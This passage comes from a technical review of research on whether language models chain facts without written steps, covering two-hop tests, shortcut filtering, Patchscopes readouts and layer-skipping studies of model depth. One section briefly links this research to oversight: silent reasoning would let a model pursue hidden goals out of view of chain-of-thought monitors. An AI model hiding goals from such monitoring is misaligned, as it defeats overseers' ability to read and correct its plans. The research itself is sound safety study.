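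It also conflicts with what happens in small transformers, where a fact that has never served as a second hop in training can't be used as one. OLMo's training data had never given John Doe as the mayor of the city containing a particular temple. Feng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning stores a fact redundantly in many layers, and that pretraining has already built the components that read it. They think a model learns these components when it is trained on the consequences of facts it already knows. In support, they found that further training did not produce the ability if all the consequences came before the facts.

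### Why the bridge entity's form matters

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the problem was that a model might represent the bridge entity differently as an output than as an input. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as output, but the second lookup needs Hay as input. Shi has since tested this idea on their questions about invented people and real things, using 18 sets of facts and 1,380 two-hop questions.

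Shi's method adds a term that pulls the residual stream at the end of a phrase such as "Nadia's favourite programming language" towards the state the original model has when it reads "This is about Scala". If $h$ is the first vector and $e$ the second, both taken at the layer where the second hop finishes reading the bridge entity, the term is

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

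The training includes no two-hop questions. The table gives the share of them that each model answered correctly without a chain of thought.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Input vector as target | 17% | 11% |
| Logit lens as target | 22% | 20% |
| Shi's method | 49% | 41% |
| Second hop alone, with the real thing named | 67% | 66% |

The comparison uses the same position and layer for all the targets, so the earlier attempts at supervision probably failed at least partly because they aimed at the wrong vector. In a separate test on edited facts, Shi changed only the target and got the same pattern in three models, with results of 62 to 71 percent using the model's own reading of the entity and 22 to 27 percent using its input or output vector. But the method needs a bridge entity that the model can already read, so it can't be applied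 directly to Hay and doesn't explain the original failure with two invented facts.

### From a general failure to a mixed result

In November 2024, Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general ability to chain facts without writing out the steps. They compared this with the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't answer questions that start from B. As further evidence, they tested nine leading models on real facts. Without a chain of thought, the models scored zero in more than half of the question categories. The researchers suspected that the models succeeded where the facts had appeared together in pretraining. They considered the result hopeful for safety, because if models can't reason silently, they have to plan in text that people can read, which will make hidden goals harder to pursue.

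The experiment with natural facts made that position untenable. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* warns that failures may come from artificial training set-ups, just as successes may come from shortcuts. It no longer recommends two-hop questions as a way to judge whether written reasoning is enough to oversee a model, and instead suggests giving agents realistic tasks while a second model monitors their chain of thought. In the discussion, one author conceded that they might have "over-updated a bit" because they had expected something like the reversal curse. But the author maintained that a success rate of 20 percent makes latent two-hop reasoning unreliable.

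That reading seems fair. One clear success refutes a complete inability, but 20 percent on simple questions doesn't establish a general skill. Shi still uses the original name, "two-hop curse," for a failure that is only partial.

### Do fine-tuned facts stand in for pretrained ones?

The usual objection to these experiments is that fine-tuning doesn't teach a fact the way pretraining does. Balesni and colleagues replied that they had used many paraphrases, that the models could reason about the new facts in writing, and that the reversal curse occurs with both kinds of training.

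Karmim and colleagues provide a more direct reply because they included their invented biographies in the pretraining data. After pretraining without two-hop examples and fine-tuning on one-hop questions, GPT-2 answered at least 97 percent of one-hop questions correctly and 1 percent of two-hop ones. For people without two-hop training text, models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters all stayed at 1 percent on two-hop questions, even after fine-tuning on such questions about other people. So learning facts in pretraining is not enough by itself for answering two-hop questions. Two-hop text helped only with the people it covered, and even for them three-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent.

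They conclude that a model must meet people in two-hop contexts during pretraining before it can chain facts about them. Taken literally, this is too strong, since Nadia and John Doe were in no such contexts. But in their own experiment the bridge entity was always another person from the same group. Comparing the studies by bridge entity gives a more consistent picture:

| Study | First fact | Second fact | Bridge entity | Result without written steps |
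|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Invented | Chance |
| Karmim and colleagues, people without two-hop text | Pretrained | Pretrained | Invented | 1–2% |
| *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* | Fine-tuned | Natural | Real | About 20% |
| Feng and colleagues | Natural | Fine-tuned | Real | Right answers rank higher |
| Dai and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Real | 5–18% |

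On this reading, how well the model knows the entity that links two facts matters more than when it learned them. Tokyo appears in many training sentences, as the answer to some questions and the subject of others, so the model has probably formed one representation that serves for both, whereas it knows Hay from only two facts. Dai and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they taught six models new facts about real genes, drugs and academic papers, because both facts were new but the entities were not. Accuracy was low but above zero, though some correct answers may just repeat a recently learned name.

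A familiar bridge entity can't be the only condition, because small transformers fail to use isolated facts as second hops even when the subjects of those facts appear in many two-hop examples. Repeating a name isn't enough either. Lin and colleagues suggest that examples that repeat a bridge entity help explain why pretrained models do better than synthetic ones, but the invented training data already contained such repetition. For example, the answer to "In which city was Hay born?" begins with "Hay".

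A cleaner experiment would fine-tune one model on two new facts about a real city and two about an invented one, with the same wording and amount of training. If the model could combine the two facts only for the real city, the failure with Russ and Hay would reflect how little the model had learned about Hay. If it failed for both cities, the way fine-tuning stores facts would be the more likely cause.

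## Correct answers that skip the middle step

A model can answer a multi-step question correctly without working out the middle step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" often occur in the same training text, and the model may simply associate them without finding the year. It may not even use her name, because "United States" is a likely guess whenever a question asks for a country. A model may also need only part of a name, such as "Washington" when asked for the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located.

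Claude 3.5 Haiku has a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips the bridge entity, Texas, but replacing Texas with California showed that the model could use the bridge entity too. Most tests of two-hop questions check only the answers, so what they can show depends on the choice of questions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small models on 20 chains, including one from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. A correct answer to that question is very weak evidence of two-step reasoning, because the tower is itself in Paris. The mistakes are more informative. The models knew nearly all the single facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions correctly, and when they were wrong they typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

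### How SOCRATES excludes shortcuts

In a follow-up to the Stevie Wonder experiments, Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions designed to prevent such shortcuts. They paired facts from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped pairs with an obvious link between subject and answer. The Johansson question fails this test because the answer is also her country of birth. Where the bridge entity was a country, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess it from the name of the person or university, and dropped the question if either guessed correctly.

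The researchers then searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their names. This reduced roughly 100,000 questions to 32,000, and they removed some questions of the most common type to get the final set. The search can't rule out every shortcut, because most companies don't publish their training data.

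The last filter, which follows Biran and colleagues, depends on the model. The researchers discard a correct answer as guessable if the model also gets it right with "the person" in place of the name, or without the description of the bridge entity. They also discard correct answers in which the model writes out the bridge entity first or lists several candidates. Among the remaining questions, they define

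$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{both single facts and the two-hop question correct}}{\text{both single facts correct}}$$

The guessing filter removes only correct answers, so this measure tends to be too low. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and could have guessed 10 of those 20. Its score is 10 out of 90, or 11 percent, even if it found the bridge entity all 20 times.

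### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, none released later than 2024. The two best had these scores without a chain of thought:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Country as bridge entity | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year as bridge entity | 6.7% | 5.7% |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 92.8 percent overall.

The overall latent scores mostly reflect the mix of questions. The bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166. Of the country questions, 123 ask for a national anthem, so the scores above 80 percent cover a narrow kind of question. They probably don't come from shortcuts that the document search missed. When the researchers also removed questions whose subject and answer appeared together in Google Search results, the scores of five models fell by an average of only 3 percent of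 their original value.

It is unclear why years are so much harder. There are fewer years than countries to choose from, since most of the year questions are about Nobel Prizes, which began in 1901. Years are also familiar to any language model, so familiarity alone doesn't make a good bridge entity. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining text combines facts about countries more often, but they didn't test this. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, they found that the model represented the bridge entity more often when it was a country, so at least some of the difficulty seems to arise in the first hop.

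A successful first hop may not be enough to produce a correct two-hop answer. Karmim and colleagues found that GPT-2 could learn both facts about an invented person and still almost never combine them unless its training data included two-hop text.

Writing down the bridge entity largely solves the problem. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed with a chain of thought, it had written the wrong bridge entity 96 percent of the time. Asking it to think step by step without writing anything didn't help; it scored 6.1 percent. Accuracy also rose much more with model size when models used a chain of thought than when they didn't.

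To measure the effect of shortcuts, the researchers made a second set with nearly the same mix of question types but no filters. Average scores were about three times as high. Pan and colleagues conclude that much of models' apparent reasoning is illusory. That may be too strong, because the unfiltered questions probably involve better-known people and places, and because the guessing filter lowers the SOCRATES scores. Shortcuts are still a serious problem for older tests. For 85 percent of the questions in Compositional Celebrities, an earlier two-hop set, the subject and answer occur together in a single public corpus.

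OLMo 7B provides the clearest evidence that models can answer these questions without shortcuts, because its developers published all its training text in order. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which the model learned both facts at some point in training, couldn't guess the answer, and had no training sequence containing both the subject and the answer. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, 12 of them only after learning both facts. The success rate is low, but co-occurrence can't explain the correct answers.

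### Old answers after an edit

If a model takes a shortcut, changing a fact in the middle of the chain should leave its answer unchanged. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked for this in GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. They used 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of two- to four-hop questions built to test whether edits to single facts carry over to questions that depend on them. For more than two thirds of these questions, the subject and the answer occur together in Wikipedia. For example, Twitter and the United States, the subject and answer of "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?", occur together 35,435 times.

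In 15 to 24 percent of cases, depending on the model and the editing method, the model gave the new answer to every single-hop question but the old answer to at least one of three wordings of the multi-hop question. Ju and colleagues attribute these failures to shortcuts. The old answer could also come from genuine multi-step reasoning, if the edit missed a second stored copy of the fact. But the failures were more common when subject and answer occurred together more often, which favours the shortcut explanation.

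They then tried to remove the shortcuts in questions whose subject and answer occur together more than ten times, by setting to zero the MLP units that contributed most to the original answer. The share of old answers after editing fell from 29–32 percent to 21–25 percent in Llama 2, and by less than 4 points in GPT-J. These units therefore help produce the old answer, but they may not bypass the bridge entity, since a unit that performs the last step of a genuine chain would also promote that answer. Correct new answers increased by less than 3 points, so removing the old answer seldom led the model to the new one.

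### Sums without intermediate results

In arithmetic, researchers can change an intermediate result directly. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 models to answer problems such as "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d" without writing any steps, using arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. When the problems always listed the steps in order, the model solved all new problems of up to five steps, the longest in its training. It also solved 99 percent of those with six steps and nearly 90 percent of those with seven.

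Activation patching showed that this model did calculate intermediate results. In the example, d is 15, and it stays 15 if the problem changes to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10". Replacing activations with those from the changed problem affected the output in the first two steps but had little effect from the third step on. When the new numbers also changed d, replacing activations continued to affect the output after the second step. The later steps therefore depended on the value of d and not on the numbers that produced it, which is good causal evidence that later layers use earlier results.

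A model trained with the steps in random order learned a different method. Given "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b", it can add up the numbers with their signs to get 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This fails if b = 3 − a, because subtracting a reverses the signs of 6 and 2. On five-step problems, the model's accuracy was 92 percent when no variable was subtracted, 20 percent with one such variable and 4 percent with two. The accuracy of the model trained on ordered steps varied only slightly.

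An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the same weakness. Its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent when two variables were subtracted. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables. This suggests that it relied on a running total, but Lin and colleagues could examine only its answers, and subtracting a variable may just be harder.

### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

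Shortcuts are one possible explanation for layer-order inversion, in which the final answer becomes readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues looked for this inversion in MQuAKE questions where the model answered both the full question and each of its single-hop questions correctly. The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first detected each entity.

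| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The averages are in reverse order only for four-hop questions in Llama 3, where they differ by 1.4 layers. To reduce noise, the researchers kept only the 10 percent of descriptions most similar to the question. The gap then shrank to 0.2 layers when they chose these descriptions from the whole dataset, and to 0.8 layers when they chose them separately for each question.

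These averages can also mislead because each includes only the questions where Patchscopes finds the entity, so the two columns may cover different questions. Comparing the layers within each question avoids this problem. In Llama 3, the answer became readable first in 37 percent of 258 two-hop questions, 46 percent of 185 three-hop questions and 70 percent of 116 four-hop questions. So the answer tends to become readable first in long chains, even though the averages differ only slightly.

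### Broad recall, then extraction

Liu and colleagues explain this by extending the three-stage account of single-fact recall. In their recall-and-extract account, early MLPs retrieve many related facts at once. They do this at the subject and also at later tokens, where the wording so far can bring up the final answer before the model has worked out every bridge entity. Attention in deeper layers then selects the answer from this material. A chain of hops is just one route to the answer, alongside direct recall. Leaving out any other routes, the probability of the answer $e_k$ is

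$$P(e_k) \approx P(\text{chain}) \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} P(e_{i+1} \mid e_i, r_i) \;+\; P(\text{direct})\, P(e_k \mid \text{direct})$$

If each hop succeeds 80 percent of the time (an invented figure), a two-hop chain succeeds 64 percent of the time and a four-hop chain 41 percent. At 60 percent per hop, a four-hop chain succeeds only 13 percent of the time. Direct recall should therefore matter more for long chains and weak models. But nobody has measured these probabilities, and with suitable values the formula could fit almost any result.

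The causal tests support only part of the account, because neither model clearly shows both an early answer and a strong dependence on it. Llama 3 shows the inversion, but early activations at the last tokens have little effect on its output. Those activations matter more in GPT-J, where their effect grows with the number of hops, but the answer came after the first bridge entity on average at every length.

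Changing attention outputs in deep layers at the last token also had clear effects, which grew with the number of hops. This fits late extraction, but it also fits a chain of hops, which would need attention to bring its results to the last token. None of these tests shows that the important activations contained the answer. Showing that would require replacing the answer that Patchscopes finds there with a different one and checking whether the output changes to match.

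### Is the early answer a guess?

Patchscopes can give the right answer even when the model hasn't worked it out. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about invented people, then used a copy without that training to describe its activations. When the facts had been assigned at random, Patchscopes still named the right favourite sport for 24 percent of people and the right board game for 27 percent, but almost never the right food or drink. The researchers suggest that some attempts succeed by chance, because there are few sports and board games to choose from and the method makes many attempts. Many MQuAKE answers are countries, cities or languages, which are also easy to guess by chance.

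The information in a description can also come from the reading model's own knowledge. When Li and colleagues taught the facts only to that model, Patchscopes scored 24 to 50 percent, about the same as when both models knew them. Liu and colleagues used one model in both roles, so the description might mention the bridge entity even if the state represents only the subject. This could make both bridge entities and answers appear too early, so it doesn't by itself explain the inversion.

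Other methods suggest that early predictions are mostly provisional. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than three quarters of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, and the model later replaced about 80 percent of these. In Llama 3 8B, correct one-token answers to single-hop MQuAKE questions first became the top prediction around layer 20. Ranking first is a stricter test than appearing somewhere in a description, but this result makes it unlikely that the model has settled on a four-hop answer by layer 4.

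Gupta and colleagues also found that models narrow down the kind of answer before choosing one. On multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D rank highest by the middle layers, and the model chooses between them later. When the researchers inserted an early state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative, Pythia still answered with a letter, but a late state made it answer "positive" or "negative". This supports the general idea of broad recall followed by selection. It also suggests that the form of a question might be enough to make its answer readable early, for instance if the question asks for a capital and the answer is London.

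The guessing test from SOCRATES, which replaces the subject's name with "the person", could check where the early answer comes from. If the answer is still readable at layer 4, it comes from the wording of the question. If it disappears, the model may directly associate the subject with the answer, which would be unsurprising because the two often occur together in MQuAKE. Liu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model knew each individual fact, but this doesn't rule out either shortcut.

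The inversion counts against only one of the layered account's four claims, the one about order. Entities don't always become readable in the order of the hops, so the strict version, in which every multi-hop answer comes from successive lookups in successive layers, is probably wrong. The inversion doesn't count against the claim that models compute intermediate results, since bridge entities were readable in both models. It also doesn't test whether later layers use those results, because nobody replaced a bridge entity in these experiments. Nor does it contradict the claim that harder questions use more layers. In Llama 3 the answer became readable earlier as the chains got longer, but the layer at which an answer first becomes readable isn't the layer at which the model finishes working on it.

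## Removing layers from Llama 3.1 70B

Removing layers is a more direct way to find out which ones a model needs. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers, and their results are the strongest evidence against the layered account. If that account is right, harder problems should use more layers, and later steps of a calculation should happen in later layers. The researchers found no sign of either and concluded that the second half of the network mainly refines the prediction.

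### Earlier removals and reorderings

A transformer still runs when a layer is removed, because the residual stream passes to the next layer without the removed layer's output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected how well a model predicted text.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers whose output closely resembled their input, then briefly fine-tuned the remaining model. Llama 2 70B could lose up to about half its layers before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell sharply to the level of random guessing. The scores of Qwen models fell this way after the models lost about 20 percent of their layers.

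*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their next-token prediction accuracy. The paper divides a forward pass into four stages. In the last two, the model assembles candidate tokens and then suppresses irrelevant features, so the idea that late layers refine a prediction was not new.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in reverse order, in random order, or in parallel. Most scores fell only gradually. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one lowered scores more than skipping them did, so the layers aren't interchangeable, even though their order often matters little.

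Mathematics was the main exception. In both of these last experiments with Llama 2, scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell much faster than scores on knowledge tests. Sun and colleagues suggest that some reasoning within a single pass depends on the order of the layers. Another possibility is that small errors accumulate while the model writes out a solution. But when Gromov and colleagues asked pruned models to write a chain of thought before answering MMLU questions, scores held up about as well as without one. The two teams disagree about HellaSwag, which tests choosing a plausible ending to a text. Gromov's team found that any pruning lowered HellaSwag scores and counts the test as reasoning, while Sun's team groups it with the less sensitive tasks.

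More recent work shows that pruning damages arithmetic itself. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and tested only the first token of its answers to 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing layers near the middle reduced accuracy substantially, even though the model did not have to write out any steps. The damage was also hard to repair. After fine-tuning on GSM8K problems, a pruned Llama solved 51.5 percent of new problems, against 79.3 percent for the full model. Pruned versions recovered about 90 percent of the original performance on multiple-choice tests.

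So the model needs some layers for mathematics that it doesn't need for knowledge tests. But these results don't show that it combines reasoning steps across layers, because a model that can no longer add 7 and 5 will fail a word problem however it combines the steps. Csordás and colleagues worked mostly on mathematics because it seemed the most likely place to find steps combined this way.

### How much each layer adds

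They began by comparing the size of each layer's addition with the size of the stream it adds to. If $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer $l$, the relative contribution is

$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

Like most of their main results, this one comes from ten random GSM8K problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, fell sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

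They also measured whether each layer's addition points in the same direction as the stream. A negative cosine similarity suggests that the layer erases something, a value near zero suggests that it writes something new, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens what is already there. The similarity was negative through most of the first half of the layers and turned sharply positive around the middle.

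Neither measure alone is strong evidence about reasoning. The residual stream grows as layers add to it, so an output of the same size is a smaller fraction of the stream in later layers. A small addition could still contain the bridge entity, and a layer that writes a new fact while strengthening old ones would appear only to strengthen them.

### Skipping a layer

The skipping experiment tests dependence between layers directly:

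1. Run a prompt and record the residual stream $h_l$ at every layer.
2. Run it again without layer $s$, by setting $\bar h_{s+1} = \bar h_s$, and record the new stream $\bar h_l$.
3. For each later layer $l$, calculate how much its addition has changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ adds exactly what it added before. The researchers took the maximum over all tokens and prompts, which favors the layered account because even a layer that matters only occasionally would register.

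Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers' contributions much less, yet affected the model's output about as strongly. Late layers therefore matter to the output but depend little on one another.

In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The architecture explains part of this, since only layers 71 and above, for example, can read what layer 70 wrote at an earlier token. But the effect was weak even on the layers that could read it.

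The logit lens's predictions also changed at about this depth, moving quickly towards the model's final ones from the middle onwards. A different kind of intervention also points to two phases. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions about months, days and clock times, interventions based on the input had larger effects in early layers, while those based on the output had larger effects in later layers.

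This is good evidence that Llama's late layers mainly refine the prediction. If layer 60 regularly looked up a fact about something that layer 50 had retrieved, skipping layer 50 should have substantially changed layer 60's addition.

### Erasing a token

Csordás and colleagues tested through how many layers each token continues to affect the answer. They replaced the residual stream at one token and layer with an average taken over many GSM8K examples. If this changes the answer, the model was still using information from that position. If the model calculates step by step, numbers used in later steps should remain important until later layers.

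On an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, then stopped mattering at the same time. The researchers call the results on a two-hop question "somewhat less clear", although erasing tokens in the second half of the network still had little effect. A second, gradient-based method gave similar results.

Each of these plots shows only one question. Arithmetic may also be a poor test of whether a model works through steps in order. A model that adds up signed numbers, as some of Lin, Xie and colleagues' GPT-2 models did, has no later steps to compute in later layers. The two-hop question is a better test, but its result was less clear.

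### The depth score

The most systematic test compares problems of different difficulty. For each layer $l$, the researchers averaged the effect of skipping it on later layers at later tokens, which gives its importance $e_l$. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

A four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would have a score of (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10 = 2. With equal importances, the score would be 2.5. The score rises when a model relies more on its later layers.

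The team calculated this score for the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops, using 20 random examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty in either dataset. The same was true of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 3 models.

This is the most direct evidence against the claim that harder problems use more layers, but an average over layers can hide a short chain. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model each have an importance of 1 and the other 40 each have an importance of 0.1. The depth score is 24.1. If a harder question makes layers 45 and 46 five times as important, the score rises only to 24.5. With 20 examples per level, a change that small could easily be indistinguishable from noise.

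The choice of tokens is another problem. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, point out that the depth score averages over all the tokens of an answer. Solutions to MATH problems are usually written out in steps, so a harder problem may take more tokens rather than more layers per token. On MQuAKE, the model predicts the first token of its answer at the end of the question. The score separates earlier from later tokens at points inside the answer, so it seems to leave out the position where a model would finish its latent reasoning.

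### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

Deeper models usually perform better. Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that the number of layers predicted benchmark scores even after they controlled for width. The extra layers might carry out new steps, or they might divide the same work into smaller steps.

To find out, the team trained linear maps that predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. They trained one map $f_{lm}$ for every pair of layers, or 1,344 in all, and measured the relative error

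$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{\text{1.5B}}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} \rVert}$$

Layers of the small model best predicted the layers at the same relative depth in the large one, such as halfway up. If the large model did something new in its extra layers, those layers should be hard to predict from the small model. The team concluded that the large model is mostly a stretched-out version of the small one.

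The comparison covers only one pair of models. A low overall error also doesn't rule out differences that matter, because a bridge entity may take up a small part of a long vector. The result makes it unlikely that most of the extra layers do something entirely new, but a few could still perform an additional lookup.

### Models that use more of their layers

Qwen 3 32B, covered in the paper's appendix, is an exception. It used all its layers, and the late ones contributed more than the early ones. Its early layers seemed to gather information without building on what other early layers had computed at previous tokens. From about layer 40, the model combined this information, and a single layer moved most of it to later tokens at once. So not every large transformer underuses its second half, but even in this model the depth score didn't rise as problems got harder.

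Transformers with 244 million parameters, trained from scratch on arithmetic, did use more layers for later steps, especially in a design that reuses its layers. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of data, average measures suggested deeper computation, but individual examples showed a change only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives further evidence that a standard transformer can learn to use its depth. In models trained for logical deduction, adding layers did the most to make unwritten reasoning more reliable. As the number of layers grew from 8 to 128, the gap between direct answers and written reasoning closed for problems no deeper than those in training. If Llama doesn't use its late layers this way, its training is a more likely cause than its architecture.

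### Whether the chain fits in the first half

Two or three hops don't need 80 layers. When Llama 3 70B answered Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions correctly, both the bridge entity and the answer had become readable by about layer 31 on average. The small models that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch followed four hops with five layers. A short chain could therefore finish before the middle of Llama 3.1 70B and leave the second half to refine the prediction.

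This explains the skipping results well, but not the flat depth score. Even within the first half, a four-hop question should use deeper layers than a two-hop one if each hop needs the result of the previous one. Anyone who still claims that harder problems use more layers has to argue that the depth score was too coarse to detect the difference, which is plausible but isn't evidence for the claim.

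Csordás and colleagues go further and say that models don't break a problem into subproblems and recombine the results. Their data can't support so general a claim. The experiment that replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku is direct evidence that the model uses an intermediate result. Csordás and colleagues discuss circuits of this kind, but say they know of no mechanism that a model sometimes uses to produce its output and sometimes as a step towards something else. The Texas features come close, because they normally led to "Austin" but led to "Texas" when the features that promote capitals were suppressed.

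### Compensation after a removal

Removing one part of a model can change what the others do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual heads in models of various sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

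Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this is not really repair. On their account, some units oppose a signal all the time, and when the signal disappears, so does the opposition. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Instead of deleting the one or two units that carried about half of the verdict, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of their signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later unit $r$ to the right verdict followed a nearly straight line:

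$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ opposes the signal. If its own contribution is 1 and its slope is −2 (invented figures), it lowers the score of the right verdict by 1 in normal operation and raises it by 1 when the signal is removed. Anyone who looked only at the output would underestimate the signal by 2. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

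A pruned model's good score is weak evidence that the missing layers did nothing, because the remaining layers may have compensated for them. This objection is weaker against the main skipping result. If late layers compensated for a missing one, their own additions would change, and the measure would count that as a strong effect. In the second half of Llama, the additions hardly changed.

### Later tests of depth and difficulty

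Other researchers have since repeated these measurements, though not on any language model released in 2026. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applied them to Qwen 2.5 models and to DeepSeek-R1 versions of those models, which were trained further to write long chains of thought. The paper used HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 (a set of difficult competition problems) to locate the layer at which additions switch from erasing the stream to strengthening it.

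| Model (layers) | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (48) | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64) | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (64) | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version, 32B (64) | 42 | 42 | 46 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that depth doesn't adapt to difficulty, and that the DeepSeek versions reason better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply for each token. In five of the six models with 14 or 32 billion parameters, though, the switch came three or four layers later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag. The sixth, the instruction-tuned 32B model, showed no such difference, and competition problems differ from everyday texts in more than difficulty. Hu and colleagues also admit that their measures are somewhat unstable. For the smallest DeepSeek version, a measure based on the logit lens gave a depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24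 on AIME24.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the skipping measures to newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 12B. They found that later layers depended most on the middle ones. In those middle layers, a probe trained to recognise a pattern such as "cat dog dog cat" also transferred best to the same pattern in other words. This puts the important computation somewhat later than the Llama results do, but the study again used only ten GSM8K questions and didn't compare levels of difficulty. Protein models also have weak late layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in a model with 15 billion parameters, skipping much of the second half had little effect on the layers after it.

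Curth and colleagues designed a cleaner test of difficulty, using stories that link people by 2 to 10 family relations. The model has to name the relation between two of these people in one token. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John's sister is Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. All the links are in the prompt, so the task tests how a model combines relations, not recall of facts.

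In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The researchers also changed one relation in a story and restored the original activations at different layers and positions, using up to 30 stories per condition. Information about that relation generally moved to other positions at earlier layers in longer stories than in shorter ones. The models seemed to use more layers for longer stories by starting earlier, which only partly matches the prediction that harder problems require deeper layers.

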